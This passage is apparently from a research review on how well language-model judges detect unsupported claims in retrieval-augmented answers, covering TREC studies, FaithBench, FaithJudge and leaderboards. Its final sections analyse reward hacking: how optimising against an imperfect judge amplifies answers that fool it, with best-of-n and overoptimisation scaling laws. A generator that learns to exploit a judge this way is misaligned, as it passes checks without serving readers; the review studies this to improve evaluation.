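If the independent assessor had also accepted every grade on which GPT-4o and NIST agreed, GPT-4o would match this assessor on about 78% of the from-scratch pairs, and NIST's assessors would match on about 70%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

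One extra reader isn't enough to support that conclusion. The independent assessor labelled half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while NIST's assessors labelled 47% of them as having no support. A lenient reader will tend to side with the more lenient of two labellers, which was usually GPT-4o. The second row of the table also counts against having assessors edit GPT-4o's grades. Assessors who had seen GPT-4o's grade and overruled it should have had good reasons, yet the independent assessor still sided with GPT-4o more often than with them.

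A second language model can't settle disagreements between GPT-4o and NIST's assessors either. Llama-3.1-405B relabelled the same pairs, and on those labelled from scratch its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The sample contains only disagreements, so agreeing with one side means disagreeing with the other. Both models chose partial support about half the time, which suggests that their agreement reflects a shared tendency to choose that label rather than independent confirmation.

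### A newer judge at TREC 2025

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges might do better. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions were longer, and NIST's assessors graded answers to 17 of them.

The newer judge scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did, by roughly 0.13 on average. GPT-4o's average gap in 2024 was similar, at 0.11.

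GPT-OSS-120B scored systems higher than the human assessors did, but unevenly, by about 0.04 to 0.31 among systems with at least moderate scores. Assessors gave one system 0.75 and another 0.49, while GPT-OSS-120B gave them 0.79 and 0.80, nearly eliminating the difference. Upadhyay and colleagues call the judge a reliable surrogate for comparing systems, which is fair for the ranking as a whole but not for every pair of systems.

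### An audit of generative search

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) used three more recent judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions with claims that cited YouTube videos. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then used the same prompt to check 11,943 claims against the cited videos' transcripts, titles, descriptions and upload dates.

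Two annotators checked the judges on separate samples of about 100 claims each.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. For example, according to passage 1 of the leap-year answer, a 365-day calendar drifts away from the seasons. A claim that such a calendar "soon becomes useless" goes further, but some readers would accept it. Nobody adjudicated the 12 claims, so annotator 1 may have been too lenient. Grok more often disagreed in the other direction, accepting 14 claims that annotator 1 rejected.

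Results on the 4,080 claims about general topics show where the judges differ. The last two columns combine the published error rates with the published share of each error type.

| Judge | All unsupported claims | Details absent from the source | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 5.7% | 11.3% |

The judges flag similar amounts of invented detail, such as dates and names that the video never mentions. Almost all of the threefold difference in their totals comes from how much overstatement they flag. A developer who reports an error rate from one of these judges is therefore also adopting that judge's definition of overstatement, perhaps without knowing it.

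The human check can't establish which total is closer to the truth, because Gemini had accepted half the claims in each sample but accepted about 95% in the full data. In the second sample, Annotator 2 agreed with all 50 of Gemini's acceptances, so Gemini missed none of the 46 unsupported claims there. However, zero errors in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to 6% among accepted claims. At that upper limit, Gemini could miss as many unsupported claims in the full data as it catches. Estimating false acceptance properly requires people to label many more of the claims that the judge accepts.

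### Other recent measurements

The highest agreement comes from narrow tasks. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade whether short quotations supported 70 clinical claims. The model's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, about the same as the 0.85 between the two annotators. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, to classify citation failures in search-based answers along five dimensions. That model's kappa with the majority vote of three annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88.

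A high agreement rate means less when most labels are the same. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-120B on checking whether reports about news articles contain the answers assessors expected. Like FaithJudge, the judge saw human-labelled examples on the same topic. It agreed with the assessors on 86.7% of labels, but about 86% of the assessors' labels were "none", so a program that always chose "none" would have agreed about as often. Kappa was 0.50. The test measures coverage rather than whether cited passages support the reports.

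There are fewer recent results for small checkers. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a small model read an answer, then trains a classifier on the model's internal activations. With models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, this method had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 to 0.75 on RAGTruth. On HaluEval, where most errors are planted, it almost perfectly separated items with errors from those without. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found the same contrast with fine-tuned detectors, which had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval and 66% to 69% on datasets with natural errors. It also found that prompting a general model was competitive with trained detectors, unlike in RAGTruth's original results.

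The next table puts these measurements beside two from earlier sections. Its order isn't a ranking.

| Judge | Text | Unit and labels | Agreement with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TREC 2024 answers | Sentence and one passage, three grades | 56%, kappa 0.33 | Thakur and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | TREC 2025 reports on news articles | Report and expected answer, four labels | 86.7%, kappa 0.50 | Zhang and colleagues |
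| GPT-4o-mini | Search-based answers | Citation, five classifications | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 | *Verified Misguidance* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Clinical claims | Claim and quotation, three grades | Kappa 0.81 and 0.86 | *Verifiable by Construction* |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | Answers citing videos | Claim and transcript, yes or no | 80.4% to 95.0% | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B's responses | Response, yes or no | 82%, kappa 0.64 | *TPA* |
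| Claude Opus 5 | Sentences written from supplied facts | Output, scored 1 to 5 | Quadratic kappa 0.755 | Kochelka and colleagues |
| Small models with a trained classifier | RAGTruth test responses | Response, yes or no | Balanced accuracy 0.71 to 0.75 | *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* |

The agreement figures in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that GPT-4o-mini is a better judge than GPT-4o. The tasks differ in how much text the judge must read and how many labels it can choose from. Merging partial and no support, for example, would raise GPT-4o's agreement at TREC from 56% to 74% without changing any judgments. The sampling differs too. *Verifiable by Construction* chose its 70 pairs by the judge's own grades, so they contain a more even mix of good and bad claims than the judge would see in use. The Claude Opus 5 figure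 comes from 108 new items, which matters because another judge in that study did much worse on them than on the items used to tune the prompt.

### Auto-Judge

Comparing judges fairly requires running them on the same recent answers. The Auto-Judge resource from Farzi and colleagues collects nearly 16,000 answers and reports, all with citations, from three TREC 2025 tracks. These are the RAG track, the news track that Zhang and colleagues ran, and RAGTIME, which also asks for long reports.

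Each judge receives the questions and the answers with their citations and produces labels, a ranking of systems or both. The organizers hide the teams' names and delay publishing the official results so that nobody can train a judge on them. Researchers can submit a judge as runnable code, which lets the organizers test it later on new systems or deliberately altered documents.

In the first experiments, two language models from 2024 graded how relevant each answer was to its question. On the RAG track, the $\tau$ between their rankings and the official ranking was about 0.5, compared with 0.26 for a baseline that uses word matching and length. The official ranking rewards answers for containing important information, so this result doesn't concern faithfulness.

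Farzi and colleagues tested a faithfulness judge on RAGTIME, but the official support scores there come from another language model. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each citation supported its sentence, and the reference scores came from Auto-ARGUE, an automatic scorer running Llama-3.3-70B. Although the judge reused Auto-ARGUE's prompt, $\tau$ was only 0.47, meaning the two put about 73% of system pairs in the same order. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of model version and a different way of combining the labels. The result shows how fragile such rankings can be, but it does not measure agreement with people. RAGTIME could be used for that if its organizers add human support labels.

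### Which errors recur, and in which direction?

Thakur and colleagues read some of the disputed TREC pairs and found several recurring mistakes by GPT-4o. It sometimes rated a sentence as partially supported when the sentence only shared the passage's theme. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It also overlooked details at the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported. This is a reason to split long sentences before judging them, such as the one in the leap-year answer that ends with a clause about Julius Caesar.

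People made different mistakes. NIST's assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, so they graded supported sentences as unsupported. They occasionally accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they knew it was true.

Numbers and names are easier to check than overstatement, because a specific detail is either in the source or not. The video audit is consistent with this, since its three judges found similar rates of invented detail, though they may not have flagged the same claims. None of these studies reports how often a judge accepts wrong numbers specifically, so a developer who cares about doses or prices would have to measure it.

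Long sources may make hallucinations harder to detect, but there is little evidence for this. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark whose sources average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions. Detectors have plenty of room for improvement on both, so length can't be the only cause.

Missing evidence has a clearer effect. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, about half of which it had rejected from the text alone. With the videos, it accepted 62.6%, a net increase of about 125 claims, because some of the support was on screen. A RAG judge that sees only the first cited passage can likewise reject a supported claim when the support is in the second.

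LLM judges can be more lenient or stricter than human annotators. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B were more lenient than NIST's assessors, and Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient than both annotators in the video audit. GPT-5.2 was stricter than annotator 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stricter in all 14 of its disagreements with the two clinical annotators. Valjakka and colleagues also found that changing only the criterion in the prompt greatly reduced GPT-5.4's false alarms but increased its misses. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge, or an old one with a new prompt, will err in the direction that published results suggest.

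## Do collections built from older models miss the errors of newer ones?

Most of the text that people have labelled for support comes from generators that few developers still use, such as RAGTruth's six models from 2023. A judge's score on that text can be out of date even if its labels are perfect, because newer generators make different kinds of errors. Suppose a judge catches 90% of blatant errors, such as a wrong date, and 40% of subtle ones, such as "always" where the passage has "usually". If 80% of an old generator's errors are blatant, the judge catches 80% of them. If only 20% of a newer generator's errors are blatant, the same judge catches 50%. In general, its detection rate is

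$$s = \sum_k p_k\, s_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of errors that are of type $k$ and $s_k$ is the share of those that the judge catches. Better generators change the $p_k$.

Some evidence suggests that judges miss subtle errors. When Huang and Lane had GPT-5-mini look for unsupported text in six datasets, it entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked. GPT-5.4 then classified the missed spans and attributed 64% to annotator mistakes. Overgeneralisation was the most common kind of error among the rest. But this evidence relies on one language model's classification of another's misses, and no person checked it.

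### AggreFact

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether detectors do worse on newer generators. It combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and split the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest group came from models that predate the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The newest came from fine-tuned models such as BART, PEGASUS and T5, all older than ChatGPT.

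The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the detectors and the average across the eight detectors that have results in every group. CNN/DM contains CNN and Daily Mail articles, and XSum contains BBC articles with very short summaries.

| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest models | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
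| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Average of eight | 73.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 60.1 |

On CNN/DM, the average fell by 13 points and the ranking of the detectors changed. QAFactEval was the best detector on the oldest summaries and QuestEval the worst, but QuestEval did better than QAFactEval on the newest. A score for the whole CNN/DM set would hide this, since the oldest models wrote 70% of its test summaries. Many of those models' errors were obvious, such as repetition.

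There was no such fall on XSum, so newer summaries aren't always harder to judge. The labels may also partly explain the CNN/DM result. Tang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group and used balanced accuracy, which rules out a badly placed threshold or a change in the share of errors as causes. But they could not hold the annotators fixed. The nine datasets had different instructions, and 100 summaries that appeared in two datasets had opposite labels. CLIFF, which covers BART and PEGASUS, had kappas between annotators of only 0.35 and 0.45, and labels that noisy lower every detector's score.

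### FaithBench

AggreFact has no summaries by large language models. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten such models summarize 75 short passages, which gave 750 summaries. The models came from eight families: GPT, Llama, Gemini, Mistral, Phi, Claude, Command-R and Qwen. Most were the smallest current model in their family, chosen because more people use cheaper models.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect span, labelled it and wrote a note explaining the label. A browser tool highlighted the sentences in the passage that were closest in meaning to the selected span. At least two people labelled each summary, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements.

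The labels include two intermediate categories. The counts below come from Tamber and colleagues, who gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose. The examples are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Leap-year example | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports everything | The Earth takes about 365.24 days | 203 |
| Benign | Not in the passage, but true or sensible enough for readers to accept | Julius Caesar introduced the rule | 84 |
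| Questionable | Annotators could reasonably differ | A 365-day calendar soon becomes useless | 67 |
| Unwanted | Contradicts the passage, or is neither supported nor true | Napoleon introduced the rule | 396 |

Even after discussion, agreement depended on how the categories were grouped. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, was 0.75 for consistent against unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when questionable became a separate class and benign counted as consistent. In the first round, before discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

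The intermediate labels matter more for some generators than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks joint third of the ten models if only unwanted content counts, with 48% of its summaries affected, but seventh if benign and questionable content also counts, with 83% affected. The annotation rules can therefore change both a generator's measured error rate and its rank.

Bao and colleagues tested 20 combinations of detector and prompt. Fourteen had a balanced accuracy below 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ragas, which splits text into statements and checks them, did best, at 62.3% with GPT-4o as the judge. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, it scored 56.2% with a simple prompt and 52.2% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most detectors erred mainly by accepting unwanted content.

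The scoring rule is an awkward fit for RAG because it counts benign content as acceptable. A strict judge that rejects the Caesar clause therefore loses marks for applying the usual definition of faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues dropped the benign and questionable summaries, and o3-mini's best score was then 68.8%, compared with 58.9% in the original test. (The prompts and reasoning settings differed too, so the rule doesn't explain the whole gain.)

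### How much of the low score comes from selection?

The passages in FaithBench are far from typical, because they come from roughly the most disputed ninth of the about 1,000 articles in Vectara's leaderboard. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors over the leaderboard's summaries and kept the 115 passages with the most disagreement, each with at least seven disputed summaries out of ten. They later removed 40 passages, mostly because they were noisy or needed specialist knowledge of sport.

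A judge could do badly on that ninth and still do well overall. For example, a judge that labelled 60% of those summaries correctly and 90% of the rest would be about 87% accurate on the whole leaderboard. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for challenging samples. Their abstract is easier to misread because it cites accuracies near 50% as evidence of how much detectors need to improve.

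The same judges' scores on collections not selected for disagreement help separate the effect of selection from the effect of the age of the models that wrote the summaries. Tamber and colleagues ran the judges on the newest part of AggreFact, RAGTruth's summaries and TofuEval's meeting summaries. All the judges assessed whole summaries, and the last three judges used the same prompt. The figures are balanced accuracy, and an asterisk marks judges that helped select FaithBench's passages.

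| Judge | AggreFact: BART, PEGASUS, T5 | RAGTruth: models from 2023 | TofuEval: models including GPT-3.5 | FaithBench: models from 2024, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-1.0, Vectara's first checker | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3* |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 |
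| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5* |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

The first three detectors date from around 2023 and do much worse on text from large language models than on older summaries, so the worry about old collections was justified for them. A developer who chose HHEM-1.0 for its 78.9% on AggreFact would have got a checker barely better than guessing on RAGTruth. The other four detectors do about as well on RAGTruth as on AggreFact. Their scores drop sharply only on FaithBench, which suggests that most of the drop comes from how FaithBench's summaries were selected. The exact share is uncertain because no unselected sample of the same ten models' summaries has human labels.

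### FaithJudge

FaithJudge improves a judge by showing it how people labelled other summaries of the same article. In the main test, Tamber and colleagues put nine of an article's ten FaithBench summaries in the prompt, with the marked spans, their labels and the related parts of the source, and had the judge assess the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best plain prompt. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries, so its false acceptance rate was still 19%, and it wrongly rejected 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

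The gain is smaller on ordinary material. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the closest to RAG, labelled examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%. The gain also depends on the judge. On FaithBench, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 57.9% with its best plain prompt to 71.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, didn't improve.

More examples mainly helped the judge catch more errors, while its false alarms rose slightly. This makes sense if different models make similar mistakes about the same article. Once a person has marked the Caesar clause in one summary, the judge only has to recognise it in another. The examples would then help less with a new generator that makes new mistakes. The 84.0% was measured with labelled examples and test summaries from the same ten models, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

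The method also needs labels for every source. This is practical for a fixed benchmark, which reuses the same articles for each new model. But a live RAG system retrieves different passages for almost every question, and a training run may use thousands of passages. Labels for one set of passages don't indicate what a different set supports.

On the FaithBench articles, FaithJudge's ranking of the ten generators was much closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's existing leaderboard. With all three kinds of marked content counted, FaithJudge reversed six of the 45 pairs relative to the human ranking, and the leaderboard reversed 16. Tamber and colleagues have since used FaithJudge to rank 30 models. It flagged Gemini 2.5 Pro on 18 of 72 FaithBench articles but on only one of 139 RAGTruth questions. Questions can therefore go out of date as well as answers. If a newer model almost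 never fails on the old questions, even a complete human annotation of its answers would contain too few errors to test a judge.

### Vectara's new leaderboard

Vectara replaced its original leaderboard in late 2025, partly because the top models' scores had become too close. The new one uses more than 7,700 articles, up from about 1,000. They run as long as 32,000 tokens and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are technical or otherwise complex. The prompt now forbids inference and outside knowledge, limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length, and lets a model decline. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 as the current checker and May 2026 as the latest update.

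Measured hallucination rates rose sharply. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. The articles and the prompt changed together, so it is unclear which caused the rise, and the rise is not evidence that the models got worse.

The surprising order may be partly due to HHEM. Stronger models may add more inferences, which the prompt forbids, or they may paraphrase in ways that HHEM wrongly flags. Flash-Lite's low score limits how many false alarms HHEM can raise on that model's summaries, but not on other models' summaries. Vectara's announcement reports no human check of the new summaries. FaithJudge couldn't easily replace HHEM here, since labelling nine summaries for each article would require about 69,000 annotations.

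### Recent comparisons of old and new text

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge three human-labelled RAG collections. One of them, TRIVIA+, was introduced in the same paper and contains answers from a large commercial model released in 2024 and two smaller open models. The last four columns below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy reported in the paper.

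| Collection | F1 | Flawed answers | Detection rate | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 0.62 | 18% | 86% | 21% | 0.83 |
| Dolly, with noisy retrieved passages | 0.65 | 43% | 66% | 27% | 0.69 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.69 | 35% | 82% | 29% | 0.77 |

The judge's F1 was highest on TRIVIA+, the newest collection, but its balanced accuracy was higher on RAGTruth. F1 is higher on TRIVIA+ because errors are about twice as common there. The judge detected nearly the same share of errors in both collections, so there is little sign that the newer models' errors were harder to detect. It detected the smallest share on Dolly, whose generators, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are about as old as RAGTruth's. The collections also differ in source length. The judge's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.72 for medium-length sources and 0.62 for long ones, and RAGTruth has no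 long sources.

Huang and Lane's figures may not show that older models' errors are easier to find. GPT-5-mini's F1 for finding flawed sentences was 0.89 on summaries by models that predate large language models, 0.57 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.49 on FaithBench's. But 91% of the oldest summaries contain an error, and they average only 20 words. If each is a single sentence, a program that flagged every sentence would score higher than GPT-5-mini did.

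Comparing generators within one collection avoids some of these problems. RAGTruth's generators answered the same questions, and the same annotators labeled their answers. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for Mistral-7B, so the better generator's errors were no harder to find. This is limited evidence, because GPT-4's errors are concentrated in the business descriptions, and a detector could raise its AUROC for GPT-4 just by treating that task as riskier.

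*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, changes only the generator. It fine-tuned detectors on errors planted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors planted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. On its first task, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors hadn't merely learned Qwen's style. But all three models planted errors from the same list of types, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors would work if a better generator made different types of error.

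None of these comparisons includes a generator released in 2026, so there is little data on how well current judges detect errors made by the best current models.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would give an old and a new generator the same questions and passages. The same annotators would label the mixed answers under the same rules, without knowing which model wrote each one. The questions must be hard enough for the new generator to make mistakes. One judge, with a fixed prompt and threshold, would then label all the answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that researchers usually test different families of detectors on different splits and generators, which makes even the detectors hard to compare.

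The two sets of answers will still contain different shares of errors. The evaluator can compare detection and false-alarm rates anyway, but needs to reweight the samples to the same share of errors before comparing F1 or raw agreement. Annotators should also record the type of each error. If the judge catches 90% of wrong dates from both generators but a smaller share of the new one's errors overall, the mix of errors has changed. If it catches a smaller share of the new generator's wrong dates, errors of that type have become harder to detect, which reweighting the old collection could not have predicted.

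Most of the work in comparing a judge's detection rates on older and newer generators is finding enough errors. With 100 errors from each generator, a measured drop in detection from 80% to 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If 3% of the new generator's claims are unsupported, annotators would have to label about 3,300 claims to find 100 errors.

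## Does agreement on a benchmark predict how a judge fares in training?

A judge that agrees closely with human annotators on a benchmark can still be a bad choice for training. One possible reason is a labelling failure, where the judge mislabels some answers and the model learns to produce answers like those. Another is a criterion failure, where the labels are right but the criterion leaves out something that readers care about.

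A judge that accepts any claim with a precise date will mislabel some claims, and a person who checked the trained generator's answers would notice. Even with a perfect judge, though, the generator could learn to answer the leap-year question with only the sentence "The Earth takes about 365.24 days to travel round the Sun." Passage 1 supports this sentence, so the answer scores 1.0 and every annotator agrees with the label, although the answer doesn't explain why February sometimes has 29 days.

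Checking labels against people can't reveal a criterion failure, because people who apply the same rule give the same label. Finding one requires asking a different question, such as whether the reply answers the user. Copying from the passages is another example of a criterion failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A scoring rule reduces a complicated goal to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score, and training favours whichever are easiest to produce.

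Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, had a judge choose between pairs of short Chinese essays by a small model, then trained the model on those choices with DPO. The judge had first answered all 16 pairs correctly in a test with known answers. After training on 240 pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had picked the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which it was consistent. The essays in a pair differed by at most 100 characters, so each choice may have been reasonable, but the model learned to prefer brevity in general and shortened its essays by much more than that. Qian noticed because the study had set a limit on length in advance. This is one small experiment, but it shows that a test with obvious answers reveals little about a judge's weaker preferences.

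### How training multiplies a rare error

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-$n$ sampling. The generator writes $n$ answers, and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of a generator's answers fool the judge into giving its top score, and that these answers always outscore the rest. The chance that the judge picks one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

A benchmark of 1,000 answers from this generator would contain about ten that fool the judge. Correcting the judge's labels on all ten would raise its agreement with people by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error for a sample of that size. A benchmark built from other models' answers might contain no such answers.

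The assumption that answers that fool the judge always win is strong. A judge that scores the share of supported sentences gives many sound answers a perfect 1.0, so an answer that fools it may only tie with them. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of the other answers also get the top score and that the judge breaks ties at random.

| Answers to choose from | Judge picks a fooling answer, no ties | Judge picks a fooling answer, with ties |
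|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 8% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 15% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.3% |

With ties, the risk levels off at 3.3%, the share of top-scoring answers that fool the judge. Errors at the top of the scale therefore matter most, and an average over all answers can hide them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about reward models, which score answers and usually learn from people's choices between pairs. Comparing a reward model's average score with a better model's misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which have more influence on training. *CriticHack* (2026) found this in robotics, where a visual reward model's overall score hid poor performance on the cases that training made more common.

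Best-of-$n$ can make any type of answer at most $n$ times as common, because it only chooses among $n$ samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the generator's probabilities. If training maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

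Suppose the fooling answers score 1.0 and all others score 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share of fooling answers rises from 1% to 11%, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ it rises to 60%. A real run may stop before reaching these shares. In GRPO with groups of eight answers, about 92% of groups would contain no fooling answer at first, so the generator would learn nothing about them from those groups. In the other 8%, the fooling answer would get the largest advantage, and each update would make such answers more common in later groups.

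### Scaling laws for optimising against an imperfect judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

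They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-$n$, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

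Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon the gains shrink and turn into losses. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to a divergence of 25, which would take more than a hundred billion samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

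Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. One kind is random noise. If a proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise and quality have equal variance, answers that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point better than the mean. Noise like this wastes part of the optimisation, which lowers $\alpha$. But the gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores stop tracking quality.

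The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels along the way should help more. The calculated gain in gold score from $k$ rounds of retraining is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$, provided that the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

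Gao and colleagues' results also offer some support for testing judges before training. Proxies with similar error on held-out comparisons reached similar gold scores at best-of-1,000, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. The conditions also favoured this result, because the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, the same gold model labelled both, and all the proxies were versions of GPT-3.

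*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from DPO and similar methods well. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. They assume that the quality of answers varies independently and follows a normal distribution. The largest possible gain is then roughly proportional to

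$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold scores well, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ itself fitted about as well.

The gain therefore grows slowly with the number of labels. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Moving the generator further than the data support gains nothing and risks making it worse. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing samples rather than training a language model, so the law still needs testing in real training runs. It also applies most directly to fine-tuned judges, since a prompted judge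 has no $M$.

A gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it limits them to failures to match its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people really want, which their set-up can't capture.

### Similar agreement, different results

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that agreement on a static benchmark can mislead. It studies general preferences, such as helpfulness and accuracy, without retrieved passages. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 scored answers to imitate it.

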